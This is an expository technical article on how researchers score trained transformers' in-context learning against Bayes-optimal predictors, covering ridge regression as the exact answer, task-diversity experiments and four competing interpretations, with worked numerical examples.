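# Testing trained transformers against the Bayes-optimal predictor on known task priors

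## The experiment and the exact answer it is scored against

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence and predicts what comes next. Large language models are transformers, and they can pick up a task from examples in their input, called the prompt. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", such a model continues with "dog". Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples improve the model's predictions, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed.

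To measure how good this learning is, we need to know how good it could be. Ordinary text can't provide that standard because nobody knows the process that generated it. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that this leaves no true posterior to check a model's predictions against. Researchers therefore make up tasks and draw them from a distribution they choose, which lets them use probability theory to determine the best possible prediction for every prompt.

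### A training run from start to finish

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set the pattern for much of the later work. Their simplest tasks are linear functions. Each training sequence has its own vector w of 20 numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The inputs x₁, x₂, … are vectors of the same size drawn in the same way, and each output is the weighted sum yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ. The transformer receives the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, … and is trained to predict each y from whatever precedes it, minimizing the squared error. It started from random weights, never trained on text, and saw about 32 million different vectors w over 500,000 training steps of 64 sequences each. Garg and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the network on prompts from newly drawn functions.

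The network in that experiment had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. At every position of the sequence, each layer uses self-attention to take a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones, with the averaging weights depending on what the positions contain. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result. Since no position receives information from later ones, a single pass produces a prediction at every prompt length. A sequence with 40 examples gives 40 prediction problems, the first with no earlier examples and the last with 39.

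The experimenter generates each sequence from a *task*, a quantity the transformer never receives, and draws the tasks from a distribution called the *prior*. For Garg and colleagues, the task is w and the prior is Gaussian. In other experiments, the task is the bias of a coin or the transition matrix of a Markov chain (a process in which the next symbol depends on the current one).

### The posterior predictive

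Write θ for the task, p(θ) for the prior, D for the examples in the prompt and x for the input whose output y comes next. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task after the examples, the posterior:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · p(y₁ | x₁, θ) · p(y₂ | x₂, θ) · …

The best forecast of y does not pick one task. It averages the forecasts of all tasks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

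This is the *posterior predictive*. If a coin's bias is drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, the integral reduces to (h + 1)/(t + 2) for the probability of another head after t tosses with h heads. Ten heads in a row give 11/12, or about 0.92. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses this prior and a second one, in which the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Under the second prior, ten heads in a row make it almost certain that the bias is 0.8, so the probability of an eleventh head is about 0.8. No run of heads can push it above 0.8, because the posterior gives no probability to biases outside the *support* of the prior, the set of tasks to which the prior gives non-zero probability (for a continuous prior, non-zero density).

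Some tasks have even simpler posteriors. Agarwal and colleagues shuffle 20 symbols and reveal each symbol's shuffled partner one at a time. Once k − 1 pairs are known, the next symbol's partner is equally likely to be any of the 20 − k + 1 unused symbols, so the exact answer is a uniform distribution that loses one option with each example. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible shufflings and the training set had 100,000 sequences, so there is almost no chance that the network memorized the right one.

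### Why training favours it

Suppose the model outputs a probability distribution q(y | x, D), and its loss is the log loss −log q(y | x, D) of the output that actually occurs. Take one fixed prompt. Many different tasks could have produced it, and across all the training sequences that begin with this prompt, the next output follows exactly the posterior predictive p. The expected loss on the prompt is therefore

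Σ p(y | x, D) · (−log q(y | x, D)), summed over the possible outputs y.

Now write −log q as −log p + log(p/q). The sum splits in two:

Σ p · (−log p) + Σ p · log(p/q).

The first part is the entropy of p, which is also the loss that p itself would incur. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, a measure of how far apart two distributions are; it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Averaging over all prompts gives

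expected loss of the model = expected loss of the posterior predictive + average KL divergence.

Only the last term depends on the model, so the posterior predictive has the lowest expected log loss under the stated prior. It is therefore the *Bayes-optimal predictor* for log loss. The training loss sums the log loss over all positions, and the posterior predictive minimizes the expected loss at each one, so the same argument covers every prompt length.

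The training procedure never computes a posterior. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, made this point for sequences. Their loss depends on the sampled data and never on the sampled task, so averaging it over many sequences takes the place of the integral over tasks. They illustrated this with a small recurrent network, an older design that carries a memory from step to step. After training on coin tosses, its memory states formed a lattice much like that of a program that counts heads and tails. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) reported that fully trained recurrent networks behave almost indistinguishably from the Bayes-optimal solution. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, proved the loss identity above for a data set plus a query and applied it to transformers. Their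 aim was practical, because for most priors nobody can work out the integral, but drawing samples from the prior is easy and training needs only those samples.

Many regression experiments use squared error, and there the model outputs a single number ŷ instead of a distribution. Let m be the mean of the posterior predictive for the given prompt. Then

E[(y − ŷ)² | x, D] = Var(y | x, D) + (ŷ − m)²,

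since the cross term 2(m − ŷ) · E[y − m | x, D] is zero. The best output is the posterior mean m, and a model that misses it pays the squared distance. A network trained this way has no reason to learn anything about the spread of the posterior.

When the outputs are noisy, the remaining variance comes from the noise in y and from the uncertainty about the task that the examples have not yet removed. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, score predictions against the noiseless function value, so their risk is the "Bayes gap" plus the posterior variance, which reflects only the uncertainty about the task. Scoring against noisy targets adds the noise variance. More training can shrink the Bayes gap, for which they also derive bounds, but the posterior variance falls only with more examples in the prompt.

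### The gap to Bayes

The main score in this literature is the *gap to Bayes*, the expected loss of the trained model minus that of the Bayes-optimal predictor on the same test distribution. When the test tasks come from the training prior, this gap equals the average KL divergence from the Bayes-optimal predictive distribution to the model's for log loss, and the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the posterior mean for squared error. The gap is then never negative, although an estimate from a finite test can be because of sampling noise.

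That guarantee holds only on average over the prior. Feder and Urbanke also run tests with some parameters held fixed, and they note that the gap can turn negative there. For example, a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to heads has a loss of exactly 1 bit per toss. After one head, the Bayes predictor with a uniform prior assigns probability 2/3 to another head, so its expected loss on the next toss of a fair coin is about 1.085 bits. The constant predictor does better on this coin, even though its expected loss is higher when averaged over the uniform prior.

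There are two ways to estimate the gap. Feder and Urbanke run the transformer and the Bayes predictor on the same test sequences and subtract their losses within each sequence before averaging, which largely cancels the variation in difficulty between sequences. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compare the predictions directly, without using the sampled outputs. They take the mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of a reference predictor, divided by the dimension of the problem. When the test tasks come from the reference predictor's prior, both methods estimate the same quantity, up to scaling. On other tasks, the second method still measures a distance between the predictors, but that distance is no longer an excess loss.

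An *oracle predictor* is given the true task, whereas the Bayes-optimal predictor must infer it from the prompt. On a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, the oracle predicts 0.8 from the first toss. Its loss is a lower bound that no predictor without this information can be expected to reach. A transformer with a higher loss than the oracle may still be optimal, because the Bayes-optimal predictor's loss is also higher, by a margin that shrinks as the prompt grows.

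### Ridge regression as the exact answer

Linear regression is the workhorse of these experiments because its posterior has a closed form. Let each of the d entries of w come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and let yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ + εᵢ with Gaussian noise of variance σ². Stack the inputs of the prompt as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs in a vector y. Prior times likelihood is then

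p(w | X, y) ∝ exp( −‖y − Xw‖² / (2σ²) − ‖w‖² / (2τ²) ).

Taking the factor −1/(2σ²) out of the exponent leaves

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², with λ = σ²/τ².

This is the objective of *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is the ratio of noise variance to prior variance. Expanding the squares gives wᵀAw − 2wᵀXᵀy plus a constant, where A = XᵀX + λI and I is the identity matrix, and completing the square turns that into

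(w − ŵ)ᵀ A (w − ŵ) + constant, with ŵ = A⁻¹Xᵀy.

The posterior is Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance σ²A⁻¹. The posterior predictive at a new input x is also Gaussian, with mean ŵᵀx and variance σ² + σ²xᵀA⁻¹x. For squared error, the Bayes-optimal answer is the predictive mean ŵᵀx, which is the ridge prediction.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, use the formula in this general form and vary both variances. Raventós and colleagues fix τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.25 in most of their runs, so their penalty is 0.25. As the noise goes to zero, so does the penalty, and ridge regression becomes ordinary least squares. Garg and colleagues could therefore use least squares as the reference, because their outputs have no noise. When a noiseless prompt has fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit it exactly, and the ridge solution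 approaches the shortest of them as the noise goes to zero.

A case in one dimension can be done by hand. Take τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, and let the prompt contain the examples (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8). Then XᵀX = 1² + 2² = 5 and Xᵀy = 1 × 1.2 + 2 × 1.8 = 4.8. Least squares estimates the weight as 4.8/5 = 0.96. The posterior mean is 4.8/(5 + 0.25) = 4.8/5.25, about 0.914, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. The posterior variance of the weight is 0.25/5.25, about 0.048, and at x = 1 the noise adds 0.25, for a predictive variance of about 0.298. The same quantities can be followed through the prompt:

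| Examples in the prompt | Least-squares weight | Posterior mean | Predictive variance at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | undetermined | 0 | 1.25 |
| (1, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| (1, 1.2), (2, 1.8) | 0.96 | 0.914 | 0.298 |

A transformer that had learned least squares would predict 0.96 at x = 1 after both examples. Its expected squared error would exceed the Bayes-optimal 0.298 by (0.96 − 0.914)², or about 0.002. This excess is tiny next to the noise, which is one reason experimenters prefer to compare the transformer's predictions directly with the Bayes-optimal ones. After the first example alone, the excess is (1.2 − 0.96)², or 0.058, and most of the difference between candidate algorithms appears at such short prompts. The Bayes-optimal prediction also depends on the prior. With τ² = 0.1, the penalty is 2.5 and the same two examples give 4.8/7.5 = 0.64 instead of 0.914.

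Because the optimal prediction is linear in x, Akyürek and colleagues can also compare weights. They hold the prompt fixed, collect the model's predictions on many new inputs and fit a linear function to them. The function's coefficients are the model's *implied weights*, which they can compare with ŵ entry by entry.

### What the argument assumes

The identity specifies the predictor that minimizes the loss. A trained network matches this predictor only if it has unlimited fresh data from the prior, enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive, and an optimizer that finds the minimum. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) lists these conditions and states that they fail in practice, so a trained network only approximates the ideal.

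Unlimited data is the ideal condition that experiments come closest to meeting. They usually draw a new batch at every step, so no sequence occurs twice, but 32 million sequences is still a finite sample. The sequences also don't always come from the intended prior. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) follows Garg and colleagues in starting with easier distributions, with fewer dimensions and shorter prompts, to speed up training.

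Capacity is harder to judge. Müller and colleagues prove that the minimizer equals the posterior predictive if some setting of the network's weights reproduces it. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the theorem holds for any architecture but does not establish whether a particular one can represent or learn the answer. The output format alone can rule out an exact match. In their regression task, Agarwal and colleagues divide the range from −5 to 5 into 41 bins, so the network can at best reproduce a binned version of the Gaussian. Gradient descent is also not guaranteed to reach the minimum for a deep network.

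Raventós and colleagues draw a finite number of weight vectors once from a Gaussian, the *generating prior*, and train on those alone. The number of distinct tasks is the *task diversity*. Each prompt then has two exact answers, depending on which prior is used for scoring. The *memorizing predictor* is Bayes-optimal for the finite list and averages only over its members (the regression papers call it dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error). The *generalizing predictor* is Bayes-optimal for the generating prior, and here it is ridge regression. The memorizing predictor has the lower expected training loss, by a margin that narrows as the list grows.

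## Four views of what trained transformers do

Researchers agree on the formulas for the memorizing and the generalizing predictor, but not on which one describes a trained network. They also disagree about whether a network that gives the same answers as one of these predictors computes them in the same way.

Four views recur, and few authors hold only one. The approximation view is that a trained transformer comes as close to the Bayes-optimal predictor for its training distribution as its size and training allow. The departure view is that trained transformers show behaviour this predictor cannot produce. The trade-off view is that the network blends several Bayesian predictors in proportions set by training. The algorithm view is that the network runs an ordinary statistical procedure, such as ridge regression, and may not represent a posterior at all.

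### The approximation view

Training on fresh tasks rewards a network for approaching the Bayes-optimal predictor, so Panwar and colleagues take that predictor as the ideal and ask how much of a real network's behaviour it explains. They think it explains several things that otherwise seem to need separate theories.

Panwar and colleagues argue that a network trained on several kinds of task needs no separate stage to identify the kind of task before applying the method for it. Suppose half the training prompts come from linear functions and half from decision trees. The Bayes-optimal prediction for this mixture is the average of the optimal predictions for the two families, each weighted by the posterior probability of that family. If a prompt is four times as probable under the linear family as under the tree family, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and they shift as more examples arrive.

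Some networks appear biased towards simple functions, which Panwar and colleagues trace to the prior. If low-frequency functions dominate the training mixture, the network favours low frequencies when the prompt is short. A mixture weighted towards high frequencies reverses this bias.

Proponents of the Bayesian view attribute the remaining gaps to capacity and training. Small transformers trained on linear regression give answers close to those of a few steps of gradient descent. This seems to support a rival theory, but Panwar and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that such a small network can compute.

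Feder and Urbanke use the task family and the prior alone to work out how the Bayes predictor would respond to conditions absent from training, such as a source that changes partway through a sequence. They then check whether the transformer responds in the same way, since a transformer that imitates the Bayes predictor should also make its mistakes. They explain that imitation is feasible because the Bayes forecast depends on the prompt only through certain summaries, such as the counts of heads and tails. Attention can select and add up the relevant tokens, which leaves the feed-forward layers to learn the map from summary to forecast. Where the summary is hard to extract, they expect the network to need more layers and more training.

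Agarwal and colleagues make the boldest claim, that small transformers reproduce exact posteriors on tasks too numerous to memorize. The claim concerns the network's input-output function, not uncertainty about the weights. They limit it to problems that a predictor can solve by eliminating hypotheses or tracking a hidden state, and exclude general Bayesian model selection. They argue that architecture matters as well as size, because some problems require retrieving earlier items by their content, which attention does well and recurrent designs do badly.

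A gap between trained networks and the Bayes-optimal predictor would count against this view if it persisted on fresh tasks no matter how large the network or how long the training. Training on a finite list of tasks already poses a problem for the view. Feder and Urbanke concede more than they need to in saying that, without fresh draws from a stable family of tasks, there is no such predictor to imitate and the match should fail. A finite list still has an optimal predictor, which memorizes the tasks, but trained networks do not always imitate it.

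### The departure view

Raventós and colleagues build their case on that trouble. The memorizing predictor estimates the regression weights as an average of the listed vectors, each weighted by how well it fits the prompt. Suppose the prompt comes from a new vector w. With standard normal inputs, the expected squared error of a listed vector wᵢ on each example is

E[(y − wᵢᵀx)²] = ‖w − wᵢ‖² + σ².

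As the prompt grows, the predictor puts all its weight on wᵢ, the listed vector nearest to w. Its excess error then stays at ‖w − wᵢ‖² even with more examples. Ridge regression's excess error goes to zero because its estimate converges to w.

Raventós and colleagues report that networks trained on a long enough list of tasks solve new tasks about as well as ridge regression does. The networks have a higher training loss than the memorizing predictor would have had on the listed tasks. Past a certain list length, further training on the same list brought the network closer to ridge regression, although a learner approaching the minimum of its training loss should have moved away from it. The researchers conclude that Bayesian inference on the training distribution cannot fully explain how transformers learn new tasks in context.

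Raventós and colleagues tested whether imprecise storage of the list could explain the network's performance, since a blurred list resembles a Gaussian. They replaced each point in the memorizing predictor's prior with a small Gaussian, choosing the width that gave the best results on new tasks. The network still did better than this smoothed predictor. They suspect some form of implicit regularization, a bias towards certain solutions that comes from the training process without any explicit penalty.

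Raventós and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" in their title in a narrow sense. Ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the generating prior, and they describe the network as Bayesian when it is trained on short lists of tasks. They deny only that the training distribution always supplies the prior. This does not explain why training would lead the network to the predictor for the generating prior, which it was not trained on, when many other predictors also fail to minimize the training loss.

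### The trade-off view

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, take up that question along with a second one: why do some networks first learn the generalizing predictor and later abandon it? Their answer applies Bayes' rule at two levels. Within a prompt, each predictor weighs tasks, as before. Over the course of training, the network weighs whole predictors:

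log odds of memorizing over generalizing = evidence from the training data − extra complexity of memorizing.

The evidence term grows with training because the memorizing predictor has the lower loss on the listed tasks. It grows more slowly for longer lists, where the two predictors nearly agree. The complexity term counts against the memorizing predictor and does not change during training. It is larger for longer lists because the memorizing predictor has to store every task, whereas ridge regression is a short formula regardless of list length. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They then model the network's output as the average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by the resulting probabilities.

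On this account, the network mostly follows the simple predictor early in training and switches to the accurate one once enough evidence has built up. With a long list of training tasks, the switch may not happen within any practical training run. The diversity threshold of Raventós and colleagues then depends partly on when the experimenter stops training. Wurgaft and colleagues also link network size to memorization, since the complexity penalty seems to be smaller for a larger network.

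Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reach a similar trade-off from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same function. For n training samples, the theory assigns each solution a cost of roughly

n × loss + λ × log n,

where λ measures complexity as a kind of effective parameter count. The posterior over weights concentrates where this cost is lowest. Since n grows faster than log n, the balance tips over time from simple solutions to accurate ones. For a short list, Carroll and colleagues expect the memorizing solution to be both more accurate and simpler, so training should go straight to it. For an intermediate list, training should pass through ridge regression first. With a long list it should reach ridge regression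 and still be there when the run ends.

Both versions use Bayesian theory to describe gradient descent, which is not Bayesian inference. Carroll and colleagues admit that the principle linking the two is still unknown. Taken literally, their theory also implies that networks always move away from ridge regression eventually, but some of their networks never did. They mention limited capacity and too little training as possible reasons and leave the question open. Wurgaft and colleagues have to fit three constants to the behaviour of the networks they describe, so a good fit is less impressive than a prediction from the prior alone would be. However, they also test the fitted formula on held-out conditions.

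### The algorithm view

A network that reads a data set and returns a prediction does the same job as least squares. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) therefore describes training on prompts from many functions as learning a learning algorithm. This raises the question of which algorithm the network has learned.

Akyürek and colleagues showed that transformers can carry out gradient descent and closed-form ridge regression on linear problems. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, extended this to logistic regression, the Lasso (least squares with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero) and gradient descent on small neural networks. In their construction, L + 1 layers approximate L steps of gradient descent, so each extra step takes one more layer.

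They also showed how a transformer could choose among algorithms, much as a statistician would. It can fit several candidates, such as ridge regression with different penalties, on part of the prompt and keep the one that best predicts the rest. Or it can compute a summary of the outputs to tell whether they are real numbers or class labels, then run regression or classification accordingly.

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist in a transformer with a slightly simplified attention rule, but not that training finds them. Bai and colleagues trained standard transformers and found that a single network came close to the Bayes error at two different noise levels, but a network that averaged over the noise levels would do so too. Raventós and colleagues point out more generally that further experiments are needed to tell whether trained transformers match the proposed constructions.

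Sceptics within this view question what matching predictions can prove. A network can compute the posterior mean by solving the ridge equations step by step, without representing how uncertain that mean is. Aswadi and colleagues extend the worry to networks that output whole distributions. The first toss has probability 1/2 of heads under a prior in which every coin is fair, and also under a prior in which the bias is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, although the beliefs are very different. A longer prompt can separate the two priors, since after one head the second gives 0.68 and the first still gives 1/2, but at any one prompt the next-toss probability gives only the mean of the posterior.

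Aswadi and colleagues take the Bayesian view rather than concluding that the network merely runs an algorithm. They propose to recover the network's implicit posterior from the sequences it generates. Feder and Urbanke also accept that matching the Bayes-optimal predictor's loss does not show that a network computes a posterior.

### Where the views meet and where they part

The approximation and algorithm views often describe the same network, one by its outputs and the other by the steps that produce them. Bai and colleagues use the Bayes error as their target, and a network that runs ridge regression with the right penalty is Bayes-optimal on Gaussian regression. On mixtures of task families, the two views can give different predictions. If the linear family predicts 1 and the trees predict −1 for the earlier prompt with weights 0.8 and 0.2, averaging gives 0.6 and selecting gives 1. The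 difference disappears as the prompt grows and one weight approaches 1, so only short prompts can show which one a network does.

Panwar and colleagues agree with parts of several views. They found that networks trained on enough families generalize to families outside the training set, which they call a deviation from the Bayesian predictor. They also saw networks generalize first and memorize later, and suggested simplicity bias as a possible cause, which anticipates the trade-off view.

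The departure and trade-off views differ partly in what they count as Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues agree that the generalizing predictor is not optimal for the training list, but they still count it as approximately Bayesian once the prior over predictors includes a preference for simplicity. The views also differ on what further training does when the list is long. Raventós and colleagues report that it moves the network towards ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues report a slow drift towards memorizing.

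The table lists each view's predictions where experiments can tell the views apart. The algorithm view has the most gaps because its proponents study how a network computes an answer and say less about which prior it ends up with.

| Point of dispute | Approximation | Departure | Trade-off | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of task families | Average of the families' predictions, weighted by posterior probability, at every prompt length | No prediction | No prediction yet; the models so far cover one family with two predictors | Selection of one algorithm from the prompt, with near-Bayes error |
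| Finite set of training tasks | Memorizing predictor, given enough capacity and training | Memorizing below a threshold of task diversity, generalizing above it | A blend that favours memorizing for short lists and generalizing for long ones | No prediction |
| Longer training on the same tasks | Closer to the memorizing predictor | Closer to memorizing below the threshold, closer to generalizing above it | Closer to memorizing at any finite diversity, after a delay that grows faster than the list | No prediction |
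| Prompts outside the training prior | The Bayes predictor's answer under the training prior, errors included | Near-optimal answers to new tasks from the generating prior, but only above the threshold | No prediction yet; the blend formula covers only sequences from the training tasks | No prediction beyond the chosen algorithm's usual behaviour on such data |
| Larger models | Smaller gap to Bayes | A higher threshold, until extra capacity stops mattering | More memorizing, because complexity costs less | More steps of the same algorithm, or a more exact one |

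## Linear regression with a Gaussian prior

Linear regression with new weights for every sequence is the natural first test because the network has no fixed list of tasks to memorize and the ridge formula gives the exact Bayes-optimal prediction for every prompt. If trained transformers failed to match that prediction here, the view that they approximate the Bayes-optimal predictor would have little support.

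### Regression without noise

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts of up to 41 input-output pairs in 20 dimensions. At first the inputs were zero in all but 5 coordinates and each prompt held 11 pairs. They added one coordinate and two pairs every 2,000 steps, so training used the full problem after about 30,000 of the 500,000 steps. They report the squared error divided by 20, so a predictor that always answers zero scores 1.

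The best possible score depends on the number of examples, k. With fewer than 20 examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the prompt exactly. The true vector w is the sum of a part in the span of the prompt's inputs and a part orthogonal to all of them. The outputs wᵀxᵢ depend only on the first part, so the examples determine it completely but do not constrain the second. Under a standard normal prior the two parts are independent, so the second keeps its prior mean of zero, and the posterior mean is the first part alone. Every other vector that fits the prompt equals this one plus a nonzero vector orthogonal to it, so by Pythagoras it is longer. The Bayes-optimal answer is therefore the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits.

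In two dimensions, suppose the prompt contains the single example x = (3, 4), y = 10. The weight vectors (2, 1) and (−2, 4) both fit it, but the shortest one that does is (1.2, 1.6). The Bayes-optimal prediction is therefore 1.2 at the new input (1, 0). It is 0 at (−4, 3), which is at right angles to the example, because the example gives no information about that direction. This assumes a prior with no preferred direction, and a prior that favours sparse vectors would give different predictions.

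The remaining error comes from the part of w that the prompt leaves undetermined. After k examples, that part has an expected squared length of 20 − k, so the Bayes-optimal error on the scale that Garg and colleagues use is 1 − k/20. This error falls linearly from 1 with no examples to 0.05 after 19 and 0 after 20.

Garg and colleagues found that the transformer's error stayed close to that of minimum-norm least squares at every prompt length they tried. Least squares has no error from 20 examples on, so the transformer's error there is its entire gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor. That gap was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. The gap at 20 examples is less than half the error that one missing example would add. This is also the hardest prompt length, because 20 random inputs in 20 dimensions often barely cover one direction, which amplifies small calculation errors. Ridge regression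 with a penalty of roughly 0.02 instead of zero would have a similar error at that length.

Two cruder methods serve as baselines for the transformer. One predicts the average output of the nearest inputs in the prompt. The other estimates w as the average of yᵢxᵢ, which avoids inverting a matrix. Its expected error is 21/k after k examples, or about 0.53 after 40, nearly a thousand times the transformer's. Garg and colleagues also ruled out that the transformer was recalling a training task, because even the best of the 32 million training vectors for a given test prompt would leave an error of about 0.2.

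They then held the prompt fixed and computed the gradient of the network's prediction with respect to the new input, which for a linear function is the weight vector. They compared its direction with that of the Bayes-optimal weights on 1,280 prompts, and the two aligned almost perfectly at all prompt lengths. They scaled both vectors to the same length, so this check covers only direction. After a single example, the ridge and minimum-norm weights point in the same direction whatever the penalty, so the check cannot tell them apart.

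Theoretical guarantees that training succeeds cover much simpler networks than this one. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that idealized gradient descent, from a suitable random start, brings a single attention layer without softmax to the lowest loss it can reach. This may differ from the loss of ridge regression.

### Recovering the implied weights

Akyürek and colleagues asked more directly which procedure the network's answers resemble. They used 8 dimensions and 40 pairs per prompt. Of the network sizes they tried, the one with the lowest validation loss had 16 layers, 4 attention heads and a hidden size of 512 (the length of the vector the network keeps at each position).

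Two scores measure how far each candidate method is from the network. The first is the average squared difference between their predictions. The second is the average squared distance between the candidate's weights and the network's implied weights, which are the coefficients of the linear function that best fits the network's answers after a fixed prompt.

The one-dimensional prompt in the ridge example has the pairs (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8). Suppose a network answers −0.90, 0.47 and 1.82 at the new inputs −1, 0.5 and 2. The best-fitting slope is the sum of input times answer, 4.775, divided by the sum of squared inputs, 5.25, which gives 0.910. Ridge regression with the correct penalty of 0.25 has a weight of 0.914 and least squares has 0.96, so this network is much closer to ridge. Solving 4.8/(5 + λ) = 0.910 gives an implied penalty of about 0.28. An error of half a percent in the weight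 therefore changes the implied penalty by about a tenth, so the penalty estimate is much less precise than the predictions behind it.

On noiseless data, the network agreed with least squares to within 0.01 on both measures (after division by the dimension) for almost any number of examples. Nearest neighbours, one step of gradient descent and a single pass of stochastic gradient descent agreed with the network considerably less. With fewer than 8 examples, the network consistently matched the minimum-norm solution.

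The 0.01 threshold is a weak test at very short prompts. After one example, ridge regression with a penalty as large as 1 differs from least squares by only about 0.003 in the same units, so agreement there barely constrains the penalty. Near 8 examples, the candidates' predictions differ enough to tell them apart, so the better fit of least squares is informative.

Akyürek and colleagues also measured how well any linear function describes the network's answers. The fit was imperfect with few examples and improved as the number of examples approached 8. The Bayes-optimal function is linear at every prompt length, so the network departs from it slightly when given few examples. The implied weights describe only the nearest linear function and leave out any nonlinear behavior.

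### Changing the noise and the prior

The noiseless result has two possible explanations. The network may have learned least squares as a fixed procedure, or it may have learned the Bayes-optimal predictor, which coincides with least squares when there is no noise. To distinguish between them, Akyürek and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the outputs, varied both the noise variance σ² and the prior variance τ², and compared the network with ridge regression at a range of penalties.

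For every combination of variances, the best-fitting penalty was σ²/τ², the one with the lowest Bayes risk, so it rose with the noise. A network that ran least squares regardless of its training data would have stayed at a penalty of zero. This is the best evidence from these early experiments that the prior and the noise level shape what the network learns. However, the comparison only identifies the closest member of a set of penalties and does not measure the difference in loss between the network and the exact answer. The agreement also depends on network size, since the shallowest networks were closer to a single step of gradient descent.

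Whether such an experiment can separate ridge regression from least squares depends heavily on the prompt length. With a prior variance of 1, the expected excess error of least squares over ridge regression is the sum of

σ⁴ / (s²(s² + σ²))

over the non-zero singular values s of the input matrix X. These values measure how far the prompt's inputs extend in each direction. A well-covered direction has a large s and adds almost nothing, whereas a barely covered one can add an enormous amount. The next table gives approximate averages for 8 dimensions and a noise variance of 0.25.

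| Examples in the prompt | Excess squared error of least squares, per dimension |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.1 |
| 7 to 9 | no finite average |
| 16 | 0.003 |
| 40 | under 0.0001 |

Akyürek and colleagues averaged their comparison over prompts with too few examples to determine the weights, where least squares and the Bayes-optimal predictor differ enough to matter. Prompts with just under 8 examples probably dominate that average, so it is weaker evidence of agreement after two or three examples. At 40 examples, a network that ran plain least squares would be practically indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal predictor.

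### The spread of the prediction

Everything so far tests only the posterior mean, since squared error gives a network no reason to learn how uncertain its prediction should be.

Multiplying both the noise variance and the prior variance by four leaves the penalty σ²/τ² and every prediction of the mean unchanged, but makes the predictive variance four times as large. For the two-example prompt above, it goes from 0.298 to 1.19. A network could therefore match ridge regression perfectly on every prompt and contain no information about which of these two pairs of variances it was trained with.

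To test the whole predictive distribution, Agarwal and colleagues trained a network with log loss on tasks defined by 3 weights drawn from a standard normal prior. The noise variance was 0.25, and the network saw 6 examples before predicting. They report that the 41 output bins, which run from −5 to 5, contain more than 99.9% of the predictive probability. But with the stated inputs and prior, about 1.5% of outputs should fall outside that range, so the bins do not cover the most extreme cases well.

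Their transformer had 4 layers and 857,000 parameters. Its KL divergence from the exact predictive distribution was 0.034 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A feed-forward network of similar size, which received the whole prompt at once but had no attention, did worse, at 0.22 nats.

Some rough calculations for the same task help to place these figures:

| Predictor | Approximate KL divergence from the exact answer, in nats |
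|---|---|
| Ignores the examples and uses the prior | 0.85 |
| Exact mean, but only the noise variance | 0.25 |
| Exact mean, with the best single variance for all prompts | 0.07 |
| Feed-forward network of Agarwal and colleagues | 0.22 |
| Transformer of Agarwal and colleagues | 0.034 |

The transformer therefore gets most of the available benefit from the six examples. It also does better than a predictor that knows the exact mean and uses one fixed spread, which suggests that it adjusts its uncertainty to the prompt, but the margin is only a factor of two. A prediction with the right mean and a standard deviation about 20% too large would have the same divergence of 0.034, as would one with the right spread and a mean about a quarter of a standard deviation off. The match is good but well short of exact, and much looser than the one this group reports on discrete tasks. The experiment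 also tests only one prompt length, with twice as many examples as dimensions, so it leaves out prompts with one or two examples, where uncertainty about the weights is greatest.

Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, explain what a network needs to predict both the mean and the spread correctly. Computing each one requires solving a linear system with the same matrix, so a transformer can run the same iterative procedure twice in parallel. At each layer, it compares its current estimate with the target and closes part of the difference.

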